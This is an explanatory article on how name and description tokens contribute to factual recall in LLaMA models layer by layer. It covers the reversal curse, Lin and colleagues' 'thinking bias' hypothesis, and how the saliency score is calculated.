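# How Subject and Description Tokens Contribute to Factual Answers in LLaMA Models, Layer by Layer

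## How a factual question passes through a LLaMA model

Factual recall means producing a fact that the input does not contain. When a model continues "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", it must draw the link between the two companies from its parameters, the numbers set during training, because the prompt names only Beats Music. The model processes the prompt as a sequence of positions, one for each word or piece of a word, and predicts the answer at the last position. Information about Beats Music must therefore reach the position of "by". Researchers measure how much each group of words contributes to the answer at each layer, then use these measurements to infer where the model recalled the fact and which words triggered the recall.

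Many of these measurements use LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compare model families partly because people who correct single facts inside a model need to know which layers to change. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, investigated why their models, after learning facts about people, could use those facts on multiple-choice questions only if the training text had stated the name first. They propose that recall starts from names, based partly on a measurement of the information that flows from name tokens and description tokens to the answer.

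### From the prompt to the prediction

The example prompt comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. A LLaMA model goes through the same steps. All of these are decoder-only transformers, networks that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it.

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It splits rare words into several tokens, but for simplicity we treat each of the five words here as one. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The embedding depends only on the token, so "Music" starts with the same vector in every prompt.

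From there each position's vector passes through a stack of layers. A layer consists of an attention part and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), and both add their output to the vector that is already there. For one position:

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here x(l) is the state at that position after layer l, x(0) is the embedding, a(l) is the attention output and m(l) is the MLP output. The running sum is called the residual stream. The formula omits the rescaling step before attention and before the MLP. In LLaMA, the MLP takes x(l−1) + a(l) as input, so it processes the attention output from the same layer.

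Attention consists of several heads that run side by side, 32 per layer in LLaMA-3 8B. At position i, a head computes a query vector from the state there and compares it with a key vector from each position up to and including i. The softmax function turns the results of the comparison into weights that are positive and sum to one. The head's output is then a weighted sum:

head(i) = A(i,1)·v(1) + A(i,2)·v(2) + … + A(i,i)·v(i)

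A(i,j) is the weight that position i gives to position j, and v(j) is a vector the head computes by applying a fixed linear map to the previous layer's state at j. Adding the heads' outputs gives a(l). The sum over j stops at i because a mask sets the weight of every later position to zero, so information moves between tokens only from earlier to later. For example, a head at "Beats" can draw only on "Beats", while at "by" it can draw on all five positions.

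The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the state by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. It cannot bring in information from other positions, but it can add information stored in its own parameters. In an example that uses the same subject, "Beats Music", Geva and colleagues split the MLP output at the subject in layer 20 of GPT-2 into its components and projected one of the largest onto the vocabulary. The tokens that scored highly included "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS", none of which appears in the prompt. Such a projection only approximates what a vector encodes, as they acknowledge, and it is least reliable in early layers.

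After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state at the answer position (the token "by" in this example) by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model predicts one token, which may be only the beginning of the answer, such as "Wash" for "Washington". This prediction doesn't use the final states at the other four positions, so information from "Beats Music" must reach "by" through attention heads in the model's layers, either directly or through a position in between.

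### The LLaMA models in the experiments

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) released models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B), along with versions trained further for chat. LLaMA-3 followed in April 2024 and LLaMA-3.1 in July 2024 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). LLaMA-3.2 added smaller models later that year. Lin and colleagues work mainly with the chat versions of LLaMA-2 7B and 13B and the corresponding version of LLaMA-3 8B. Choe and colleagues use LLaMA-3.1 8B and LLaMA-3.2 1B and 3B, and compare them with other models, including GPT-2 XL.

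| Model | Released | Layers | Vocabulary | Keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2023 | 32 | 32,000 | one set per head |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 2023 | 40 | 32,000 | one set per head |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 2024 | 32 | 128,256 | four heads share a set |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 2024 | 32 | 128,256 | four heads share a set |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 2024 | 28 | 128,256 | groups of heads share a set |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 2024 | 16 | 128,256 | groups of heads share a set |
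| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48 | 50,257 | one set per head |

Papers differ in how they count and number LLaMA layers. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 33 layers for LLaMA-2 7B and LLaMA-3 8B, and 41 for LLaMA-2 13B. Meta gives 32 for LLaMA-3 8B, so the paper evidently counts the embeddings as a layer. Choe and colleagues number layers from 0, which makes layer 15 the last layer of LLaMA-3.2 1B and roughly the middle of LLaMA-3.1 8B. Comparing models by fraction of total depth therefore makes more sense than comparing them by layer number.

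Much of what researchers know about recall comes from GPT-2, and LLaMA differs from it in ways that affect the measurements. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes, so its residual stream carries a term for word order from the start. LLaMA instead rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position, so word order influences the attention weights but adds no separate term to the stream. LLaMA also omits the constant bias terms that GPT-2 adds in its layers, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Both differences make LLaMA's residual stream easier to decompose, because it contains only the token's embedding and the outputs of attention heads and MLP layers.

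Many methods sum or average scores over a group of tokens, and the size of that group depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. The LLaMA-2 tokenizer splits every number into digits, so the "74" in "the 74th Nobel laureate in Chemistry", an example from Lin and colleagues, becomes two tokens. LLaMA-3 has a larger vocabulary and averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for LLaMA-2, so the same name or description usually takes fewer tokens.

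Choe and colleagues checked MLP width, the number of heads, the sharing of keys and values, and vocabulary size across seven models, and found that none of these design choices explained where in a network recall takes place. LLaMA-3.2 1B shares keys and values between heads and GPT-2 XL does not, yet in both the effects concentrate in early MLP layers. Alibaba's Qwen models also share keys and values, but their effects concentrate in early attention layers.

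None of the models in the table is Meta's latest. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and announced the first model in its new Muse Spark family a year later (*Introducing Muse Spark*). Its newest model with downloadable parameters is Muse Spark Open, from October 2026, which has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The LLaMA models above are dense, which means that every parameter takes part in processing every token. Layer-by-layer findings from a dense model with 1 to 13 billion parameters may not carry over to a much larger model that is not dense, and the Qwen result shows that they do not always carry over even to dense models of similar size.

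### Subject, relation and description tokens

In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject tokens are "Beats" and "Music", which name the entity the prompt is about. The relation tokens, "is owned by", specify which fact is wanted. Geva and colleagues count every token outside the subject as a relation token. The last token, "by", is also the answer position, and they treat it separately in their attention experiments. In a chat model, the answer position can be a marker that closes the user's turn rather than a word of the question.

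Description tokens can also identify an entity, by stating something true of it. For example, "the author of the Harry Potter fantasy series" refers to the same person as the name tokens "J.K. Rowling". Lin and colleagues use invented people so that a model cannot know them from earlier training. One of their training sentences is "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". A name-to-description question gives "Daphne Barrington" and asks for the description, and a description-to-name question does the reverse. In the multiple-choice form, four options follow the question, so the input contains both name and description tokens, and a researcher can compare what each group contributes.

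The labels depend on the experimenter's purpose. In the prompt "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is", Lin and colleagues would call everything before "is" a description of a person, but under Geva and colleagues' scheme the title could equally be the subject and "the director of" part of the relation. Descriptions also tend to contain names of books, prizes or places, which can themselves trigger recall. Comparing names with descriptions therefore partly means comparing a person's name with the name of something connected with that person.

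### What the state at one position contains

After the first layer, the state at "Music" can contain information from earlier tokens as well as from "Music" itself. Suppose that states have only two numbers, that "Beats" starts as (1, 0) and that "Music" starts as (0, 1). In some layer, a head at "Music" gives weight 0.7 to "Beats" and 0.3 to "Music", and passes the vectors on unchanged. It adds (0.7, 0.3) to the state at "Music", which becomes (0.7, 1.3). In the next layer, a head at "by" puts all its weight on "Music" and adds (0.7, 1.3) to the state at "by". More than a third of that contribution comes from "Beats", although the head gave "Beats" a weight of zero. A method that credits each position with all the information read from it would credit the whole contribution to "Music".

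Because of the mask, information can move only from earlier tokens to later ones. The state at "Beats" cannot contain anything about "Music", so of the subject's tokens, only the last can represent the whole company name. This is why most experiments on recall look at that position. The relation tokens come later, so their states can hold the subject too. Choe and colleagues found a sign of this when they used single-token subjects. In all the models they tested this way, including LLaMA-3.2 1B, the effect of restoring an internal state grew at the token directly after the subject.

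Geva and colleagues used a gradient method to measure how relevant each position was at each layer as GPT-2 and GPT-J processed the Beats Music prompt. The token "owned" was relevant in the first few layers, but its relevance then faded, apparently because later positions had taken up its content. The two subject positions stayed relevant until deep into the network. At the last layer, the answer position held practically all the relevance because the model computes the prediction from the state at that position alone.

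The order of the text creates a similar difficulty in multiple-choice questions. In a description-to-name question, the description comes before the candidate names, so by the middle layers the state at a name can include much of the description. A strong contribution from name positions in those layers is equally compatible with the model recalling facts from the name alone and with it having already compared the name and description at that position. Name-to-description questions reverse these roles, so the two question types together are more informative than either alone.

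### Gradients, interventions and exact sums

Researchers use the word "contribution" for quantities they obtain in three different ways. A gradient estimate is the slope of the output with respect to some internal quantity, often multiplied by that quantity. The saliency score, for example, is an attention weight times its gradient. One backward pass through the network yields the slopes for all components, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes the resulting scores as "fast, first-order proxies for intervention effects". An intervention changes the computation and measures the actual change in the answer. Causal tracing restores one state in a run with corrupted input, and attention knockout blocks one position from attending to another. Each test needs its own forward pass, and components may act together in ways that single tests miss. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that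 a complete account would require testing every combination of n components, or 2ⁿ passes, which is about 4.3 billion for the 32 attention layers of LLaMA-2 7B alone. Exact splitting uses the fact that the final state is a sum. If the last rescaling step is held fixed, each logit is the sum of one term per head, one per MLP layer and one for the embedding. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) divides each head's term further by source token. This method is exact, but it counts only what a component adds directly to the logits, not its influence on later layers.

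A toy example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose a name supplies 1.0 and a description supplies 0.5, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. The sum is 1.5, so a tiny change in either doesn't affect the output, and both gradients are zero. Removing only the name lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, while removing only the description leaves it at 1, so single removals show a contribution from the name alone. Splitting the sum exactly assigns 1.0 to the name and 0.5 to the description.

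## Models trained on facts with the name first or the description first

The comparison of names with descriptions in LLaMA-2 began with the observation that a language model can often state a learned fact in the order its training text used, yet fail when a question reverses that order. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave this failure its name. A model trained on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may learn to answer who Tereshkova was, but not who the first woman in space was.

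The reversal curse concerns facts that a model learned in training, and GPT-4 can easily reverse a sentence that is in its prompt. "A is B" is a simplification, since most facts need a different relation in reverse. For example, "Alice's husband is Bob" becomes "Bob's wife is Alice". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping A and B does not always produce a valid reversal.

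### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues tested models on invented celebrities. They had GPT-4 write the names and descriptions, and paired them at random. One set of 30 facts always gives the name first, as in the sentence about Daphne Barrington and her film. Another set of 30 always gives the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appears in 30 paraphrases that keep its order, making 900 short documents per set. An extra set presents its facts in both orders, so that models could learn that such facts are reversible.

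They then finetuned GPT-3, training the finished model further on these documents. When the question followed the training order, the 175-billion-parameter version gave the right name for 96.7% of the description-first facts and the right description for 50.0% of the name-first facts. The second task had lower accuracy partly because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly. When the question reversed the order, accuracy fell to 0.1% for the description-first facts and 0.0% for the name-first facts. For the name-first facts, Berglund and colleagues also found that, after a description, they could not distinguish the probability of the correct name from that of a random name. Llama-1 7B failed in the same way, and neither other training settings nor a much larger dataset helped.

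The reversal curse also occurs with text other than names and descriptions. In another experiment, researchers trained Llama-1 models on instructions for answering questions. The models followed more than 80% of the instructions when the question came before the answer, but less than 7% when the answer came first. GPT-4 showed a similar gap. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son as Tom Cruise. The GPT-4 result is weaker evidence because the researchers did not know how often its training text gave each order.

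### Open questions and multiple choice

All these tests required the model to produce the missing words. Lin and colleagues also tested whether it could at least recognise them. They finetuned each model for three epochs (passes through the data) on the same name-first and description-first sets combined, leaving out the set with both orders. Each model was therefore trained on facts about 30 people with the name first and 30 other people with the description first. Lin and colleagues used the three LLaMA chat models, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Vicuna, which derives from LLaMA, and later repeated the experiment with two 70B models.

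The open questions, such as "Can you tell me something about Daphne Barrington?", have no answer options. They are scored by the share of words in the correct answer that appear in the response, so 92.3% is an average overlap, not the share of questions answered correctly. In the multiple-choice test, all four options come from the same set as the fact being tested, and guessing would score 25%. The table shows Lin and colleagues' results for the five LLaMA models, in percent.

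| Model | Order in training | Open, name to description | Open, description to name | Choice, name to description | Choice, description to name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | Name first | 92.3 | 0.3 | 65.3 | 64.8 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Description first | 6.5 | 93.6 | 28.2 | 26.8 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | Name first | 95.6 | 2.2 | 66.8 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | Description first | 5.7 | 91.0 | 25.5 | 27.8 |
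| LLaMA-3 8B | Name first | 94.4 | 2.7 | 71.8 | 78.3 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | Description first | 4.9 | 86.1 | 28.1 | 31.4 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | Name first | 80.4 | 0.0 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | Description first | 2.4 | 97.5 | 25.5 | 27.0 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | Name first | 94.8 | 3.3 | 76.0 | 65.7 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | Description first | 5.5 | 95.8 | 24.1 | 26.7 |

LLaMA-2 7B showed the reversal curse on the open questions. After name-first training, it scored 92.3% on questions that gave the name and 0.3% on questions that gave the description. After description-first training, it scored 6.5% and 93.6%, respectively.

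On multiple-choice questions about people it had learned name first, the same model chose correctly about 65% of the time in both directions, although it could almost never produce their names from their descriptions. For people it had learned description first, it scored 28.2% when choosing the description and 26.8% when choosing the name, both close to guessing among four options. The 26.8% is puzzling because the model nearly always produces the name when simply asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies".

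Vicuna and Mistral showed the same pattern, scoring 67.6% to 75.4% on name-first facts and 22.3% to 28.8% on description-first facts. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, changed by only a point or two after finetuning, so the models kept their general abilities. The gap also appeared in the base versions of LLaMA-2, which rules out chat training as the cause. Lin and colleagues also tested invented novels and found that the models could use a fact in multiple-choice questions only if the training text had given the title before the plot. "Name" in their explanation may therefore have to include titles.

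### The "thinking bias" hypothesis

Lin and colleagues propose that models have a "thinking bias": when a question contains both names and descriptions, the model starts from the names and recalls facts about them. A model trained on name-first facts learns to get from Daphne Barrington to her film, and it can then answer questions in both directions. If the question gives her name, the model recalls the film and selects it from the options. If the question gives the film, the model recalls a description for each of the four names and selects the name whose description matches.

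Description-first training teaches the model to get from "Abyssal Melodies" to Uriah Hawthorne. A model that starts from names recalls nothing useful about Hawthorne, so both directions fail. This explains the 26.8%, which the reversal curse alone does not explain. The question contains the description, but the model does not use the link it learned from the description to the name.

To see where recall begins, Lin and colleagues asked four models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option (chain-of-thought prompting), and counted how often that fact began with a name. For people whose training facts put the description first, LLaMA-2 7B began with a name on 98.8% of name-to-description questions and 70.5% of description-to-name questions. For people whose training facts put the name first, the figures were 100% and 82.1%. On questions about 149 real celebrities, the original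 chat models, without finetuning, began with a name 90.9% to 99.8% of the time.

These counts are weak evidence for the hypothesis, because English sentences about people often begin with the name, whatever prompted the writer to think of the person. In one description-to-name question, LLaMA-2 13B wrote that Xavier Pendleton composed "Abyssal Melodies" and chose him. It had already picked his name from the four options before it stated anything about him.

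Writing out a fact raised LLaMA-2 13B's score on description-to-name questions about people learned description first from 27.8% to 44.0%. The written fact began with a name in 89.0% of these cases. Even if the model had answered the other 11% perfectly and still scored 27.8% on the rest, its total would have been about 36%. Some of the improvement must therefore come from cases where it wrote the name first, possibly because the description triggered the name. For people learned name first, the score on the same type of question fell from 70.3% to 48.9%, so the gap between the two training orders shrank from 42.5 points to 4.9. On name-to-description questions the gap remained large, at 96.0% against 24.6%.

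Lin and colleagues also computed saliency scores, because a model's written answers are not enough to determine which words trigger recall inside the network. The scores were higher for names than for descriptions in the middle and later layers.

### Attempts to train the bias away

Lin and colleagues trained on the description-first set alone for 20 epochs instead of three, but multiple-choice accuracy stayed near chance.

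They also tried to teach the skill by example, adding another group of invented celebrities, again with the description first, and multiple-choice questions about them with the correct answers. These questions were either included in the training data (mixed training) or used in a separate stage afterwards (question finetuning). Both methods improved scores on reworded questions about the added group, but scores for the original group stayed near chance. Adding written-out recall to the example answers made no real difference.

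Lin and colleagues conclude that training can hardly remove the bias, but their result can be explained more simply. A multiple-choice question with its answer puts a name and a description side by side, sometimes with the name first, so the examples may have taught the models the missing link from name to description for the added group. The models never learned that link for the original people, so they would still fail questions about them even if they had learned how to approach such questions.

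Autoregressive blank-infilling, which removes the curse in open questions by training the model to fill gaps using the words on both sides, gives a similar result. It raised LLaMA-2 7B's open description-to-name score for people learned name first from 0.3% to 92.1%. For people learned description first, however, the model's open name-to-description score was only 5.3%, and its multiple-choice scores were 25.5% and 24.5%. LLaMA-2 13B partly learned the link from name to description for these people, scoring 25.7% on the open questions, and its multiple-choice scores were slightly higher, at 29.7% and 33.2%. That fits the hypothesis, since a model that starts from names should improve as it learns to recall descriptions from them. A stronger test would need a model that had fully learned this link for people learned description first.

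### Pretraining text and token length

Lin and colleagues suspect that models acquire the bias from pretraining. They took 101,584 sentences containing a person's name from 16,400 Wikipedia articles and used LLaMA-3 70B to label whether the name was the grammatical subject. The name was the subject in 76.9% of the valid sentences, and the model's labels matched human labels in 94.4% of a sample of 500.

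This shows that names are common subjects, but not that the proportion causes the bias. To show that, researchers would have to train models on text with different proportions. The two training sets also differ in whether the name or the description comes first, and that order doesn't determine which one is the grammatical subject. One description-first template reads "Hailed as [description], [name] stands as a symbol of hope", where the name is the subject although it comes second. The same is true of five of the eight description-first templates that Lin and colleagues list.

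They also tested whether names work better simply because they take fewer tokens. They replaced the names with very long ones, such as "Archibald Wolfgang Montgomery Beauregard Fitzwilliam the Third", so that names averaged 21.8 tokens and descriptions 19.2. LLaMA-2 7B still scored 54.7% and 51.7% in multiple choice on name-first facts, against 25.3% and 28.2% on description-first facts. Length therefore does not explain the gap, but the longer names did lower the name-first scores of the two LLaMA-2 models by 6 to 13 points.

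Length has a much larger effect when a model has to produce the name. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, trained LLaMA-3.2 1B on 100 invented couples without any reversed facts. The training data named each wife's husband and also included sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". The model then correctly answered about half of the questions such as "The wife of Bob is?". With one-token numbers in place of names, it answered nearly all of them correctly, but with three-token names only 10%.

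### Why the two directions come apart

The parents and children in the GPT-4 test all have names, so a preference for names over descriptions cannot fully explain the reversal curse. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the effect of word order from the meaning of the relation. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on sentences about invented families, such as "A is the father of B". Answering "Who is the son of A?" requires treating "son" as the inverse of "father", but A still comes before B, as in the training sentence. Under suitable training conditions, accuracy on such questions exceeded 95%. Accuracy was far lower on questions such as "Who is the father of B?", which keep the relation from the training sentence but put B before A. For facts about people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders,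 the gap almost disappeared.

Ma and colleagues derive a similar result mathematically for a simplified one-layer transformer. When trained on forward facts alone, the model gives every candidate name the same logit on a reversed question, which matches the finding that the correct name is no more likely than a random one. With the extra sentences about Alice and Bob, the correct name gets a higher logit than the others.

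Word order can therefore explain the open-question scores in the table without any bias towards names. But it does not explain why the model fails at multiple choice after description-first training. A description-to-name question has the same order as those training sentences, so the model should do well if word order were the explanation.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, look for the cause of the reversal curse in how networks represent entities. They first gave each entity a single learned vector instead of a name made of tokens. Standard transformers then learned to reverse new facts, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means that the correct entity always ranks first. When they instead gave each entity a two-token name and let ten entities share each first and last name, accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0.0%.

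They suggest two reasons. One is inconsistency. The network forms a representation of an entity in its lower layers when it reads the name, and another in its upper layers when it is about to produce the name, but ordinary training does not tie the two together. The other is entanglement, in which learning about one entity also changes another. Suppose that an MLP layer produces the representations a and b from hidden activations α and β. If the activations stay fixed, a training step of size η changes a by

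Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

where L is the loss. The first term is the update that a needs, and the second comes from b. With α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), ‖α‖² is 2 and α·β is 1, so b's gradient has half as much weight as a's own. Similar names produce overlapping activations, and the interference builds up over layers.

A model redesigned to predict an entity's internal representation instead of its tokens could reverse facts, and adding memory layers that keep entities separate improved its performance further. Wang and Sun acknowledge that they had to know in advance where in the network the representations would be. Their account offers a reason why performance differs between the two directions, but it gives names no special role and doesn't cover multiple choice.

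### Stored separately, or stored and hard to recall

A model that answers in both directions may still store two separate facts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to reconstruct hidden words. On the invented celebrities, BERT-Large, which reads text in both directions, reached 86.4% on reversed questions. Gemma-3 4B, a decoder-only model, reached 45.0% when each full sentence followed a copy of it with words hidden. Both scores fell to 0% when training never hid the entity that came first in the sentence. The models apparently had to be trained to produce that entity before they could answer with it.

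They then compared the MLP states from which the models predict the answer to a fact and to its reverse, and found that the two states were far apart. In the decoder-only model, a linear classifier could not distinguish the difference between a fact and its reverse from the difference between two unrelated facts. In the bidirectional model, it confused reversals mainly with other facts about the same entity. Coda-Forno and colleagues interpret this as two separate entries, though they note that a nonlinear connection remains possible. Some distance is also to be expected, because one state prepares the model to output B and the other to output A. However, studies of model editing also suggest separate entries. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that an edit can change a model's answer in the forward direction without changing the reverse answer.

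Separate entries would be consistent with the thinking bias. A model could reach one entry from the name and another from the description, and description-first training might create only the second. But these experiments did not use LLaMA models or multiple-choice questions, so they cannot show that this happened in LLaMA-2.

Large recent models often recognise reversed facts that they cannot recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The answer to a direct question is the entity that the article mentions second, and the answer to a reverse question is the one it mentions first. The researchers counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it in its original context. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Letting it reason before answering these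 open questions narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple choice, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the models and about equally hard for the other four.

This agrees with Lin and colleagues' name-first results, where models chose names they could not produce. It is weaker evidence about their description-first results, because Calderon and colleagues did not compare names with descriptions. The first entity an article mentions may be a band or a place, and the training text probably states well-known facts in both orders.

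The model may also have learned the description-first facts but be unable to retrieve them for multiple-choice questions. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes models that had learned the capitals of countries but could not give them in a list format. Adding a single vector to the model's internal state raised accuracy from 0% to 92.1%, and a vector derived from capitals worked almost as well for birth years. But the question format cannot be the only obstacle in LLaMA-2, because the same finetuned model handled that format well for people it had learned name first. The failure must also depend on the order in which the model learned the fact. Of the explanations above, only the thinking bias predicts which order will fail.

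## How the saliency score is calculated

Lin and colleagues looked for the thinking bias inside the network with the saliency score, which they calculated for pairs of tokens in every layer. The score combines how strongly one position attends to another with how sensitive the model's answer is to that attention. For layer l, the formula is

I_l = | Σ_h A_{h,l} ⊙ ∂L/∂A_{h,l} |

A_{h,l} is the attention matrix of head h in layer l. Its entry in row i and column j is the weight that position i gives to position j. L is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the target token. For a multiple-choice question, that token is the letter of an option. Each entry of the matrix ∂L/∂A_{h,l} is the slope of the loss with respect to one attention weight. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, Σ_h adds the results over all heads, and the bars take the absolute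 value of each entry. The result, I_l(i,j), is a single number for the flow of information from position j to position i.

Lin and colleagues describe the score as an average over heads, but the formula is a sum. Every layer of a LLaMA-2 model has the same number of heads, so the difference only rescales all the scores by the same factor.

### Why weight times gradient estimates a removal

Suppose a researcher sets one attention weight, A, to zero and leaves the other weights in the layer unchanged. A straight line through the current point, with the slope of the loss at that point, predicts the new loss:

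L(0) ≈ L(A) − A · ∂L/∂A

Under a first-order Taylor expansion, the predicted change in loss from removing the attention is the weight times the gradient, with the sign reversed. If the weight is 0.3 and the gradient is −0.2, the product is −0.06, so removing the attention should raise the loss by 0.06. That would multiply the probability of the target token by e^(−0.06), or about 0.94.

First-order changes add up, so the sum over heads estimates the effect of removing this attention from all heads in the layer at once. The saliency score is the size of this estimated effect of cutting position i off from position j.

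The gradient also takes into account what the head copies. Because the head's output is a weighted sum of the vectors v(j), the chain rule gives

A(i,j) · ∂L/∂A(i,j) = [A(i,j) v(j)] · ∂L/∂head(i)

The bracket contains the vector that the head copied from j, and the dot product measures how far that vector points in a direction that changes the loss. A head can attend strongly to a token and still get a score near zero if the copied vector has no bearing on the answer. However, *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) found saliency and attention maps so similar on reasoning problems that it recommends attention as an approximate substitute for saliency. Where the two are that similar, a high score for names may mean little more than that the model attends to names.

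### From pruning heads to tracing label words

The formula takes its Taylor estimate from work on making models smaller. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's output by a mask variable, which is normally 1 and is set to 0 to remove the head. The slope of the loss with respect to this variable equals the head's output times the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. They took the absolute value for each example before averaging, because examples with opposite signs would otherwise cancel. By removing the lowest-scoring heads first, they could cut up to 20% of a translation model's heads and up to 40% of BERT's without a noticeable drop in performance.

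The Taylor estimate is less reliable when more attention heads are removed. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) compared it with a method based on integrated gradients, which averages the slope along a path instead of using the slope at one point. With only 10% of heads left, a model was about 60% accurate on a language inference test when pruned using integrated gradients, compared with about 40% when pruned using the Taylor estimate.

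Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, applied the estimate to individual attention weights. They studied in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. For example, a prompt might contain one review followed by the label word "Positive", another followed by the label word "Negative", and a third review for the model to classify. Using GPT-2 XL and four classification datasets, they averaged the saliency scores over three groups of token pairs: from the example text to the label words, from the label words to the answer position, and all other pairs. In early layers, scores were high from the text to the label words and low from the label words to the answer position. In deep layers, the scores from the label words to the answer position dominated.

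They then checked part of this by blocking attention in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They set every attention weight from a label word to the words before it to zero, in either the first five or the last five layers. They recorded whether the model still chose the same label and how much its five most probable next words changed. As a control, they did the same to random non-label words. The output changed notably only when they blocked label words in the first five layers. Blocking them in the last layers made almost no difference, even when extended to more layers. LLaMA-33B behaved similarly on a sentiment task with "A" and "B" as labels.

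This agrees with the saliency scores, but the result for the last five layers would be likely even if the scores were wrong. Information that enters a label word that late has few layers left to reach the answer position, or none if it enters in the final layer.

The check also concerns the flow into the label words, while Lin and colleagues measure the flow into the answer position. For that flow, Wang and colleagues mainly report a correlation. They used the attention from the answer position to each label word to predict which label the model would choose. In deep layers, their predictions reached an AUC-ROC of nearly 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This test used attention weights rather than saliency scores, and it didn't change anything in the model.

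Two of the paper's practical applications intervene in the model's processing. The first multiplied these attention weights by learned factors, which raised GPT-2 XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%. The second replaced the examples with the stored internal states of the label words and of formatting such as "Review:". GPT-J then chose the same label as with the full examples 89% of the time, compared with 71% for the best of 20 random sets of other words. The label words evidently carry much of the information needed to answer, but neither experiment tests whether the saliency score measures each layer's contribution correctly.

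### Averaging over names and descriptions

Lin and colleagues adapted the method to questions about people. Let t be the answer position, and let Name_i be the tokens of one name in the question or its options. The score for that name is the mean over its tokens:

S_nt(i) = (1/|Name_i|) · Σ I_l(t,k), summed over the tokens k in Name_i

The score for description j, S_dt(j), is the same mean over that description's tokens. Here n stands for name, d for description and t for the answer position.

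When a question contains several names or several descriptions, Lin and colleagues use the highest score. They report that averaging gives similar but less pronounced results. Using the maximum favours whichever group has more candidates, because each additional candidate is another chance for a high score. For example, if four names score 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06, S_nt is 0.06, although their average is 0.035. This favours names in description-to-name questions and descriptions in name-to-description questions.

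The score can depend on what is summed and when absolute values are taken. Suppose two heads attend from the answer position to the same name token, and the product of weight and gradient is −0.06 in one head and +0.05 in the other. Adding the products first gives −0.01, so the score is 0.01. Taking absolute values first gives a score of 0.11.

Adding the heads' values first is right for estimating what happens when all heads lose the attention together, because their effects then partly cancel. Taking absolute values first measures how much the heads do individually, even if their effects oppose each other. Wang and colleagues tried both and found "quite similar results". Later papers often take absolute values first. *METER* (2026) does so to measure flows between sections of text in causal reasoning tests, and *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) does so to measure flows between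 reasoning steps.

Suppose a name has two tokens with a total score of 0.10, and a description has ten tokens with a total of 0.30. The name has the higher mean, 0.05 against 0.03, but the description has three times the total. The mean measures how much each token contributes on average, while the total is closer to how much the whole phrase contributes. Descriptions are usually longer and contain words such as "the" and "of" that may contribute little, so the mean can be higher for names even when the description as a whole contributes more.

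The formula takes the absolute value of each token's summed product before adding up the tokens, so a phrase's total score does not estimate the effect of removing the whole phrase. For example, if one token of a description has a summed product of +0.04 and another has −0.04, each scores 0.04 and their total is 0.08, but the first-order estimate for removing them together is zero.

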